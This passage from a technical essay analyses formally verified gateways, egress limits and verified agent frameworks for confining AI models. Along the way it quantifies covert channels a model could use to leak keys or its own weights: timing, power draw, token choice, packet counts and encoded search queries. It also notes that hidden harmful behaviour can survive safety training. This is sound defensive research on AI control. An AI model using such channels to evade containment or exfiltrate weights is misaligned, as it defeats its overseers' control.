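A computer can also send information without using a port. Every computation draws power, produces heat and emits weak radio waves, and all of these vary with what the processor is doing. Trusted programs leak secrets this way by accident, and an untrusted program can do it deliberately. For example, it could run at full speed for ten seconds to send a one and sit idle for ten seconds to send a zero. Sending a 128-bit key would take about 21 minutes, and an accomplice could read it from the power consumption or the noise of the fan.

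This signal doesn't pass through the verified gateway, so the gateway doesn't affect it and a better proof about the gateway wouldn't help. The owners have to use distance, shielding and a filtered power supply, or run a dummy load that keeps power consumption constant. They can confirm by measurement that these steps make the signal very weak, but not that it is zero. An attack also needs a receiver close enough to pick up the signal, so guarding the building is part of confinement too.

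### Keeping information out

It may be easier to stop information from getting into a computation than to stop it from getting out. Someone outside a computer can use any physical instrument to observe it, such as an antenna, a microphone or a precise clock. A program inside has no instruments and can learn only from the values that reach it. If the computer works deterministically, the result is a function of the program and its inputs:

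result = *f*(program, inputs)

The same program with the same inputs would give the same result on any correct computer, so the result cannot depend on anything else about the computer or the room. For example, a program that learns Go by playing against itself would learn nothing about viruses, however capable it became.

Making a program deterministic requires removing every source of variation, including clocks, random numbers, network access and threads that access the same memory in an unpredictable order. Programs on some blockchains already run deterministically, because many computers have to reach the same result. Machine learning usually uses many processors at once, so developers would also have to ensure that the processors' results are always combined in the same order.

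The main objection is that real hardware doesn't compute *f* perfectly. Bits in memory sometimes flip at random, though this seems to be a minor problem. Large computer clusters have between 0.2 and 20 memory errors per billion device-hours, and training GPT-3 took roughly one to three million device-hours, so the expected number of errors in such a run is between 0.0002 and 0.06. A random error also carries almost no useful information. Rowhammer is more worrying because a program can cause the errors itself. By counting how many reads it takes to flip a bit, the program might be able to build a crude clock, which would make attacks like Spectre possible again. Nobody has shown that this would work in a fully deterministic system, but it is hard to rule out on a processor with undiscovered flaws.

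Deterministic arithmetic can also reveal something about the machine. In the standard 64-bit floating-point format, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 equals 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) equals 0, because the format rounds −10^16 + 1 to −10^16. A program that adds up a long list can therefore learn something about how the computer divided up the work, which may help it guess what kind of processor it is running on. Fixing the order of the calculation and treating the number format as a public input makes clear what the program is allowed to learn.

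The argument is about information entering a machine, whereas confinement is about information leaving it. Outward leaks remain hard to stop, but a program can't leak a secret it never had. The thief in the sensor example could send out an encryption key only because the key had reached it. A machine that answers requests can't be sealed completely, though, because the contents and timing of each request also give it information. The gateway therefore needs a specification for incoming traffic as well as outgoing traffic.

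### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Some researchers have proposed much more ambitious uses of formal verification in AI safety, such as proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous virus or that a drone will never hurt anyone. The main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal tools to check part of the landing system of NASA's Perseverance rover, but they proved only that the digital design was free of certain errors, not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, mostly for reasons other than software.

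Predicting physical harm would also require models and data that don't exist. Proving that a new virus is harmless might require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was close to the limit of what researchers could do. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a complete proof about a machine, a buyer would still need to check whether the machine they have is the one the proof describes. For powerful AI systems, that could require repeated inspections of hardware and code that companies would rather keep private.

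Supporters reply that engineers can design systems so that the important properties are easy to prove without simulating everything. Many of the proposed safeguards are fairly mundane. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved authority, so it wouldn't have to predict which sequences are harmful. It could also erase its cryptographic keys if someone tampered with it. Supporters also point out that engineers already build millions of reliable bridges using approximate models whose limits they understand. If AI systems make proofs easy to produce, engineers could check every design against such models, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

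The bridge example is weaker than it looks because bridge engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that followed all the rules and still fell down. Supporters accept that current engineering rules would not withstand such an adversary, and argue that a proof should therefore cover every action the adversary could take. But a proof can cover only the actions its model includes, and Spectre and Rowhammer both exploited hardware behavior that such models left out.

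The objections about simulating bodies and brains mostly don't apply to a verified gateway. Its specification describes bytes on a wire, not what people do after reading them, and engineers have far better models of digital circuits than of living cells. Because the specification leaves out what people do, the proof can't show that a permitted message is harmless. How much a program can do with permitted messages depends on how much information they can carry.

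The objection about the machine on the table applies in full, so a buyer has to know that the chip matches its design, that the right software is on it and that no other cable leaves the box. A gateway is small enough to make this inspection realistic, especially if nothing else needs inspecting. The supporters' strategy of designing for proof also works best here, because the designers can choose the protocol, the processor and the wires. But they don't control the program on the isolated computer, which may be searching for new hardware flaws like Rowhammer, so they have to leave a margin for physical effects that nobody has discovered yet.

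## How much can be sent through a protocol that is followed exactly?

If the proof is valid, the chip matches its design and no other cable leaves the machine, the temperature sensor's gateway forwards only replies that obey its four rules. But the untrusted program still chooses the reading in each reply, and a program that has obtained a secret can send it one byte at a time as a series of readings. The gateway can't detect this, because every reply obeys the rules and the gateway has no thermometer to check the readings against.

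### Counting the choices

As with the sensor's free identifier, a choice among *N* permitted messages carries at most log₂ *N* bits. If the program sends *R* messages per second, then:

capacity ≤ *R* × log₂ *N* bits per second

*N* has to count everything the receiver can tell apart, including when a message arrives and whether one arrives at all. The program can't get past this limit with codes or encryption, because a receiver who can see only *N* different things can use them to distinguish at most *N* secrets.

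The same count works for whole traces. For a given sequence of requests, let *P*ₙ be the set of reply sequences that the specification permits in *n* seconds. The program can send at most log₂ |*P*ₙ| bits in that time. Since refinement can't add traces to *P*, the limit also holds for the real machine.

Suppose the sensor's gateway sends exactly one reply at the start of each second, whether or not the program has a new reading. The program can then choose only among 256 readings, which gives it log₂ 256 = 8 bits per second. At this rate it could send:

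- a 256-bit encryption key in 32 seconds;
- 86,400 bytes in a day, or roughly 14,000 words of plain English;
- a 500-gigabyte file in about 15,800 years.

So the same gateway protects a large file very well but hardly protects a key. The figure for the file assumes that the program can't compress it further and that the receiver needs all of it.

The bound also doesn't measure how useful the bits are. One bit can answer an important yes-or-no question. If the program and its accomplice have agreed on a list of 1,024 instructions, ten bits are enough to pick one.

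### Adding the delays

If the gateway instead forwards each reply as soon as the program supplies it, the program also chooses the delay. Suppose the receiver can distinguish 1,000 delays, from 0 to 999 milliseconds beyond the required one-second gap. The choice of delay then adds about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so each reply carries about 18 bits instead of 8.

The rate per second rises less than that, because waiting takes time. A program that used all the delays equally often would send a reply every 1.5 seconds on average, which comes to 12 bits per second. It could do better by using short delays more often. By a standard formula from information theory, the highest possible rate *C* is the solution of:

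256 × (2^(−*C*) + 2^(−1.001*C*) + 2^(−1.002*C*) + …) = 1

The sum has one term for each possible gap between replies, measured in seconds, and the factor of 256 accounts for the readings. The solution is about 14.6 bits per second.

A receiver with a more precise clock could distinguish more delays. Random network delays would blur some of them, but the gateway's specification can't guarantee that. If the gateway releases replies at fixed times, the clock's precision no longer matters and the limit is 8 bits per second again, though a reading may be up to a second old when it goes out.

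### What each defence costs

Fixing the values of header fields is usually the least burdensome defence. The rule that a reply must copy the request's identifier removed 16 bits of choice per reply and took nothing away from honest users. Some fields have to be unpredictable, however. A TCP connection, for example, starts from a sequence number that outsiders shouldn't be able to guess, because anyone who does may be able to hijack the connection. A gateway can't set such a field to zero, so it has to replace the program's number with its own random number and translate between the two until the connection ends.

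Fixed-length messages use more bandwidth. If messages may be anywhere from 1 to 1,024 bytes long, the length alone can carry 10 bits. Padding every message to 1,024 bytes removes those bits, but a 20-byte message then takes up 51 times as much space. Sending at fixed times causes delays and requires the gateway to send something even when there is nothing to report.

The other two defences restrict useful content as well as leaks, because the gateway can't distinguish a real reading from one that encodes part of the key. If the sensor replied once a minute, the key would take 32 minutes to leak, but users would get older readings. If it rounded the temperature to one of 16 levels, each reply would carry 4 bits, but users would get a less precise temperature. If it reported only "normal" or "too hot" once a day, the key would take 256 days to leak, but the sensor would be too limited for most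 users.

### Earlier limits on covert channels

The US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, set numerical limits on leaks. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) summarizes them. Designers of a class B2 system had to eliminate every covert storage channel faster than one bit per second, and the system had to be able to log the use of any channel faster than a tenth of a bit per second. Class B3 extended these rules to timing channels. The highest class, A1, also required formal methods for finding the channels, although those methods tended to miss timing channels.

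A covert channel that carries a tenth of a bit per second can leak a 256-bit key in about 43 minutes. Proctor and Neumann therefore thought that most installations should avoid covert channels completely instead of slowing them down.

They were just as sceptical about adding noise. In one of their examples, a channel delivers a bit about every 17 minutes, and each bit has a 25% chance of being wrong. The capacity of such a channel per bit sent is:

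1 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.19 bits

The noise removes four-fifths of the capacity. In Proctor and Neumann's words, it means that compromise is "postponed but not prevented". A spy who has the answer to a yes-or-no question repeated for about five hours can still be 99% sure of it.

They did accept slow leaks in a few situations, such as when a secret would expire before it could get out. Otherwise they recommended giving each level of secrecy its own processor, much like Rushby's separate machines, and dividing shared resources in ways that don't depend on demand.

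### Limits on what leaves a data centre

Slow leaks matter much less when the secret is the weights of a large AI model, the numbers that training produces. These take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that their size could make them easier to protect than emails or source code. If an egress limit, a cap on outgoing data, lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave a building, stealing a 500-gigabyte model takes at least 50 days, however the thief got in.

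Bandwidth limits are already in use. When Anthropic introduced stronger security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it included what it called preliminary controls on outgoing bandwidth. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing weights. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing a model before anyone noticed would be very difficult, so they probably weren't that low yet.

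*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends that hardware cap the outgoing data rate, so that the limit works even if nobody detects an attempt to steal the model. The recommendation assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the standard calls for other controls where it isn't.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, study a case where that assumption fails. They say a busy AI service produces on the order of a terabyte of text a day. A limit high enough for the customers' answers would let a one-terabyte model out in about a day.

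Compression helps somewhat, because text compresses much better than weights do. In tests on real chatbot conversations, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) used language models tuned to particular topics to compress text to about a tenth of its encoded size. An operator who compressed all answers this well before sending them could cut the limit to a tenth.

Enforcing a limit also requires a trustworthy way to measure traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested limits on traffic between machines inside a cluster. The limits were meant to let inspectors check that nobody was training a new model there, since training requires far more communication between machines than answering users does. On two machines with four graphics processors (GPUs) in total, training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second, while answering text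 queries produced about 10 kilobytes per second. A threshold of one megabyte per second separated the two and also detected a training method designed to communicate rarely.

But the measuring software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as trivially easy to fake. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so short bursts could fail to trigger an alert. A hard cap would still limit those bursts, because it blocks excess traffic even if no one notices it.

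### Recomputing the text

Rinberg and colleagues limit how much information the text itself can hide. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then uses a pseudorandom number to pick one. The largest model they tested has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a compromised server that chose tokens freely could send log₂ 151,936 ≈ 17 bits with each one.

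An honest server has almost no choice. Its pseudorandom numbers all come from a starting value called the seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can work out what the reply should have been. The check has four steps:

1. A protected log records each prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate verification server selects some of the replies at random, in a way that an attacker can't predict.
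3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and reply. One pass covers every position at once, so checking is cheaper than writing the reply was.
4. It flags tokens that an honest server with that seed would have been very unlikely to pick.

Because of rounding errors, the two servers don't always agree exactly. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one wins. The verification server therefore has to accept any token that an honest server might plausibly have picked. If *A*ₜ is the set of tokens it would accept at position *t*, a reply that passes can hide at most this many bits:

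log₂ |*A*₁| + log₂ |*A*₂| + log₂ |*A*₃| + …

For example, if a protocol allows only one token at eleven of every twelve positions and either of two tokens at the twelfth, it can carry at most 1/12 of a bit per token, or about 0.08 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could hide less than 0.5% as much data as unchecked text could carry. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. They report a false alarm rate below 1% in their abstract, but 0.01% in their list of contributions.

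The 0.5% figure is strong evidence because it accounts for every token the check would accept and doesn't depend on guessing how an attacker would hide the data. However, it relies on an honest verification server, a complete log and the absence of side channels. The method detects leaks but doesn't stop them unless the operator holds back each reply until it passes the check.

Checking replies protects short secrets much less well than it protects model weights. If the server checks 1% of replies, a leak confined to a single reply has a 99% chance of going unchecked. A key fits easily in one reply, though weights are far too large. Even if the server checked every reply, a leak of 0.1 bits per token would let out a 256-bit key in about 2,600 tokens, or a few pages of text.

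The check is also limited to the software that runs the model. If a model's ordinary behaviour were to produce words that encode a secret, the trusted copy would produce the same words and the reply would pass. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks in which a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. If the model itself is the untrusted program, recomputation therefore leaves open the most important channel, which is the wording of the replies.

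### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for a whole data centre. It is meant for countries or companies that have agreed to restrict their use of AI and want to check each other's compliance. The gateway must prevent the operator from smuggling out the results of secret computations and the inspector from stealing the operator's data.

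The device intercepts every packet that enters or leaves. It sets padding to zero and replaces port numbers, sequence numbers and other free header fields with random values. It stores the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It also hashes their contents and sends only the hash to the inspector, who can later demand the matching data and have a secure facility recompute it.

Whoever chose the random values could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit. The result is random if at least one side's number is. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the light in the relevant cables, so both can check the device's work without trusting the same processor.

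Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much could still get through a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The last two columns of the table show their worst-case rates applied to a key and a model.

| Remaining channel | Highest rate | 256-bit key | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window | About 0.13 seconds | About 130 years |
| Choice of tokens in the replies | 40 million bits per second | Well under a second | 2.3 days |
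| Replies cut short by supposed hardware failures | About 1,250 bits per day | About 5 hours | 17 million years |

The first rate comes from a link that carries 100 gigabits per second. In 10 milliseconds it can send up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes, so the number of packets sent can carry about 19 bits (log₂ 625,000). The order of packets from different connections could carry much more. To close both channels, the device would send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, always in the same order. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

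The rate for tokens uses Rinberg and colleagues' result of about 0.1 bits per token. The theft takes 2.3 days here and more than 200 days in their example because a cluster of this size at full capacity would produce roughly 70 terabytes of text a day, compared with one terabyte in theirs. Slowing a leak 200-fold is therefore not enough by itself if the service is large enough.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated from published data on the training of Meta's Llama 3 that a cluster this large would have about 96 hardware failures a day. If each failure interrupts a reply of up to 8,000 tokens, the point of interruption can carry log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 bits. An inspector could look for suspicious failure rates, or the device could add fake failures of its own, though this would make the service somewhat worse for users.

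The device is still a proposal. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second, and they expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration. Parts of the design have precedents. Researchers call a device that rewrites free fields in passing traffic an active warden, and in 2020 one group built one from network switches that could keep up with a 100-gigabit link. The proposed device doesn't limit covert messages going into the data centre or traffic on paths that bypass it.

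### Shrinking the unexplained part

The remaining freedom in the tokens comes from rounding, so exact recomputation would remove it. If the verification server accepts only one token at each position, the reply can hide log₂ 1 = 0 bits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that two common programs for running language models already give reproducible results if the software avoids certain operations and the person recomputing the results knows details such as which requests the server processed together. Exact recomputation doesn't need identical hardware, because software can imitate the rounding of several types of Nvidia GPU.

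A related paper, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, proposes limiting the unexplained part of a cluster's output. All of the cluster's traffic passes through the inspector's device, called an interlock, which records cryptographic commitments to the encrypted data. From time to time, the inspector picks an output at random and asks the operator to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

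Information theory can measure how well the permitted computation explains a token that the cluster sent. If the computation gives that token probability *p*, then −log₂ *p* bits are unexplained. For example, a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 leaves 10 bits unexplained, and a token predicted with certainty leaves none.

The proposal describes three ways to do the recomputation without exposing the operator's data. The operator can do it inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the inspector can do it inside one that the operator controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it. Such proofs are impractical for now, since Rinberg and colleagues put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. The interlock exists only as a design with a plan for a prototype.

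None of these projects reports a machine-checked proof of any component. Rinberg and colleagues prove their bounds on paper, and their proofs cover the method, not the code that implements it. An egress limiter would probably be the easiest part to verify, because its specification can be as short as "no more than *L* bits leave in any 24 hours", which is a safety property. Rewriting headers requires more rules, but they are of the same kind as the sensor's. Recomputation would be much harder to verify, because the specification would have to describe the model's arithmetic, including how the hardware rounds.

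### Ten yes-or-no answers

An operator could permit only very short replies instead of checking long ones. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests how useful a strong model remains under such a limit. Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus, a larger model, answers them, and Haiku tries again. Only the ten answers, or 10 bits per problem, have to leave Opus's computer.

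The table covers problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not. It gives the percentage that Haiku got right on the second attempt, broken down by which model wrote the questions and which answered them.

| Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers | Average length of a full Opus solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% | About 3,200 bits |
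| Short programs (MBPP) | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% | About 2,700 bits |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% | About 18,000 bits |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% | About 11,800 bits |

Much of the improvement came from Haiku questioning its own work, which needs no bits from Opus. Opus's answers added at most a few percentage points in these four sets, and on competition mathematics the result was worse. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, which a real system wouldn't have. Allowing 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. Better questions helped more, at least for programs and expert questions, so the method may improve as small models get better at finding their own mistakes.

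The paper suggests a layered system in which the strongest model may send only such answers, and a weaker model outside writes the text that users see. The strongest model would lose most of its usefulness on the hardest problems. At 10 bits per answer, it could still send a 256-bit key in 26 answers.

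## What can these proofs do to contain AI systems?

The main appeal of using verified gateways to contain AI systems is that the proof requires no assumptions about a model's aims or training. The gateway theorem holds for every program *u*, and a language model is a program. If an operator lets a model send only ten yes-or-no answers, the model can send at most ten bits, whether it is helpful or hostile.

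Most other safety methods, such as training models to behave well, testing them, and reading their written reasoning, depend on facts about the model that nobody can verify. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites experiments in which hidden harmful behaviour survived safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer. The paper compares a verified boundary to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost.

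This independence matters more as models get better at finding flaws. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. A gateway that withstood the older model's attacks might not withstand those of the newer models, but a proof that no input makes it send a forbidden message remains true however good the attacker is. The proof still rests on assumptions, though, and a better attacker is more likely to find where they fail, such as a flaw in the chip or a connection that the designers forgot.

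### An agent as a source of arbitrary actions

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading files or calling other programs. The model itself only produces text. A program called an agent framework turns the text into an action, carries it out and gives the model the result. Moon and Varshney verify the framework but not the model.

The proof uses the verifier Dafny and represents the model as a method with no body. The method's declaration specifies only that it returns a value of type Action, so the proof has to cover every possible Action at every step.

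In the theorem, the framework is a machine that moves between states. When the model issues an action *a* in state *s*, the framework produces an event *e* at the boundary, such as opening a file, and moves to state *s*′. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) determines whether the step is allowed. If the framework rejects an action, *e* is an event with no outside effect.

Let *S* be a specification in the form of a state machine, and *I* the implementation. Each has its own version of the policy, Π<sub>S</sub> and Π<sub>I</sub>. The theorem has two premises:

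- Safety: for every sequence of actions, every step of *S* satisfies Π<sub>S</sub>.
- Refinement: *S* and *I* start in matching states. From matching states, every step of *I* has a counterpart in *S* with the same action, a matching event and a matching end state. If the counterpart satisfies Π<sub>S</sub>, the step of *I* satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>.

Every step of *I* therefore satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>, whatever strategy the AI follows. To prove this, take any run of *I*. The AI's actions form a sequence, whether it planned them in advance or adapted them to earlier results. By refinement, one can build a run of *S* with the same sequence, step by step. Every step of that run satisfies Π<sub>S</sub> by the safety premise, so every step of the original run satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>. This is the filtering half of the gateway argument, with actions in place of byte strings.

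Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework that represents an agent's task as a graph. Each node of the graph issues an action, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. They verified the loop that does this for an interface with four kinds of action, under three rules:

- The agent may read only files inside a chosen folder.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
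- It may take only a limited number of steps.

Suppose the folder is /work. If the model tries to open /etc/shadow, where Linux keeps password hashes, the framework must block it. The path /work/../etc/shadow leads to the same file, but the framework only has to block that path if the policy's definition of "inside" excludes it. If the definition only required the path to start with /work, the proof would succeed even though the model could read the hashes.

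### Specifications that require nothing

AI models wrote the specification and proof for PocketFlow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the writing and reasoning. An AI system could make the proof too easy by writing a specification that just describes what the code does, or one that every program satisfies.

To prevent specifications that merely describe the code, Moon and Varshney hide the code from the model while it writes the safety policy. It sees only the framework's interface and a template. Later steps use the code but can't weaken the policy. The result then has to pass three checks before the final verification:

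- Resolution: Dafny must be able to parse the files and check their types within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: the system removes almost all the content of the proof, and Dafny must reject what remains.
- Discrimination: a language model adds a plausible mistake to the proof, and Dafny must reject the result.

The last two resemble the deliberate changes that Fonseca's group made to IronFleet, except that they alter the proof instead of the program.

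Moon and Varshney ran the system four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Every path passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof.

Even so, one of the specifications had an empty rule. Suppose a policy requires every file on a list of files read to be inside the folder. If the agent fetches its documents another way and nothing adds files to the list, the rule is true because the list is empty. Something like this happened with the document agent, whose operations didn't fit the template. When the model was given the code, it identified the mismatch and left the relevant field blank. Without the code, it used the field for the agent's own operations under a different name, which gave the rule something to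 check.

Both versions passed all three checks, because the checks test a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a check that every rule applies to something that can happen.

### What lies beneath the framework

A network stack turns messages into exact bytes, and the lightbulb's proof connects such bytes to the processor's circuits. An agent framework works at a much higher level, handling actions such as "call the search tool", and the tool may be a large program that nobody has verified. PocketFlow's proof covers a state machine written in Dafny, but not the Python that Dafny compiles it to.

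The trusted computing base therefore includes the policy, the definitions of which states and events match, Dafny and its compiler, the parser that turns the model's text into actions, and a small piece of code that connects the parser to the verified loop. The layers beneath these are the Python interpreter, the operating system with its drivers and network software, and the hardware. Moon and Varshney leave those layers to ordinary sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. Sandboxes have flaws too. They mention Copy Fail, a recently disclosed bug that had let programs gain extra privileges in the Linux kernel for almost a decade.

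Moon and Varshney's main assumption, which they call effect exclusivity, is that every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the verified interface. This is the same requirement as complete mediation. The accidental internet connection in Anthropic's tests would have violated it. So would a tool that let the agent run its own Python code, because that code could open a network connection without going through the framework. They argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable model is more likely to find a way around the interface.

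Other proofs about agents rely on the same assumption. For example, *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that an agent never reaches an unsafe state if the monitor controls every action. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes making this assumption more realistic by giving access credentials only to the component that carries out approved actions. An agent that got around the framework might then reach a company's database but couldn't log in. Withholding credentials wouldn't stop it from sending data to a server that accepts messages from anyone.

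An approved action can also carry a secret. If a search query may contain any of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, 39 characters are enough to encode a 256-bit key. A policy that checks only the name of the tool would let the query through. Moon and Varshney conclude that the guarantee weakens as the interface allows more, and that offering a general command line removes most of it.

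### Agents that need a command line

Programmers use agents largely because they can run arbitrary commands, so a gateway that forbids this would make them much less useful. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a prototype from Google DeepMind that allows any command but controls its effects. It works in four steps:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system and holds back its network requests.
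2. It records what the command asks the operating system to do and translates this into simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file".
3. A policy engine written in Lean checks the actions.
4. If the policy allows all of them, Tether saves the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not a list of the company's servers. The agent uploads the report, overwrites it with the server list, and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because copying the list into the file labeled the file "sensitive". The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate files. When Tether can't determine whether information flowed from one file to another, it treats the information as having flowed.

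The Lean proofs cover the policy engine. For example, they show that a denied action leaves the engine's record of sensitive data unchanged. Users can also prove properties of their own policies, such as that no network access follows a read of a sensitive file. The proofs do not cover the operating system, the recording of system calls, their translation into actions, or the network proxy.

On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack that Sistla and colleagues counted as in scope, but also blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. They excluded attacks that involve systems Tether can't trace, such as databases, though Tether can block all access to those systems. They also excluded "purely semantic attacks", which break no rule about where data may go. These would presumably include an agent writing a subtle flaw into the code it was asked to write.

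### A proof with every output

The systems above compare an agent's actions with a policy. Quinn Dougherty's formal confinement instead makes the AI prove that each of its outputs is acceptable. The user writes a precondition *P* and a postcondition *Q*. The AI, which runs inside a box, supplies a program *c* and a Lean proof of:

{*P*} *c* {*Q*}

This means that if *P* is true when *c* starts, *Q* is true when it finishes. The program leaves the box only if Lean accepts the proof. For example, a user who wants a program that swaps two numbers could write "*x* = *a* and *y* = *b*" as *P* and "*x* = *b* and *y* = *a*" as *Q*. The AI could answer with:

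*t* := *x*; *x* := *y*; *y* := *t*

The prototype uses Imp, a toy language with little more than variables, arithmetic, branches and loops. Imp programs can't open files or call other programs, so they satisfy Lampson's rules almost automatically. The "verification burden", the ratio of the cost of supplying the proof to the cost of the program alone, was between 1.5 and 4.2. According to *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), an attendee's notes on a talk about the idea, the approach did not work well with the best models of the time. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, as the TLS and xv6 projects show.

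Even a proved program can carry a hidden message. The AI could also swap the numbers like this:

*x* := *x* + *y*; *y* := *x* − *y*; *x* := *x* − *y*

Choosing between the two versions conveys one bit, and the names of temporary variables could convey many more. A gateway could rename the variables in a standard way. The proof should stay on the isolated computer, because the AI chooses the steps and the proof may be much longer than the program.

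*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. Each request to use a tool comes with a Lean proof that it respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and carries out the request only if the proof is valid.

In the main example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. If the agent has already committed 900 euros and wants to book a room for up to *m* euros, it has to prove that 900 + *m* ≤ 2,000, which it can do only if *m* is at most 1,100. If a fraudulent email leads the agent to try to send the passport to a different address, the agent can't prove that the address is approved, so the Airlock blocks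 the message.

This partly answers the objection that a narrow protocol suits few tasks. The family doesn't have to list every acceptable plan in advance, and the agent can book the hotels in any order and revise its choices as prices change. But the agent has to produce a proof for every request, and the family and the agency both have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and a description of what each tool does. The contract also limits harm more than it limits information. If 16 hotels satisfy all the rules, the agent can still send 4 bits of information through its choice.

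Some conditions, such as whether a hotel suits a family, can't be expressed as a formula. For these, the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and treat its verdict as true. A hotel that fooled the expert with misleading photos would satisfy the contract. Systems like this are also more exposed to bugs in proof checkers than the lightbulb was, because the untrusted AI writes every proof and can try any number of times.

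### Separate cores for the model

A box for AI also needs hardware that keeps the model inside. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose a new kind of hypervisor, which is a program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores and caches with the programs it controls, so those programs may be able to spy on it. Guillotine gives the model its own cores, which have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. To send a message, the model has to go through these steps:

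1. It writes a request in a shared area of memory and interrupts one of the hypervisor's cores.
2. The hypervisor examines the request.
3. If the request is reasonable, the hypervisor operates the network card itself.
4. It puts the result in the shared area and interrupts the model's core.

The hypervisor can also pause the model, inspect its memory, and stop it from creating new executable code. The hypervisor limits how often the model can interrupt it, so the model can't overwhelm it with requests.

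Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor's software to be formally verified and point to seL4 as a precedent. The separate cores would make complete mediation easier to establish than it is for an agent framework running on Linux. These proofs would rule out faults such as buffer overflows, but would not by themselves rule out forbidden messages. Guillotine relies on a detector to recognise dangerous behaviour, and that detector is treated as a black box that must be trusted. A verified filter with a narrow protocol could replace part of it.

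In case its software fails, Guillotine also has six levels of isolation, from normal operation to destroying the equipment with fire or flooding. In between, administrators can restrict the model's connections, block them all, unplug the cables or cut them. Three of the seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but at least five must agree to relax it, so a model would have to persuade five people to loosen its restrictions. Guillotine is only a proposal. It would need new processors, and it could slow large models down considerably because they couldn't use graphics processors directly.

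### Permitted messages that mislead

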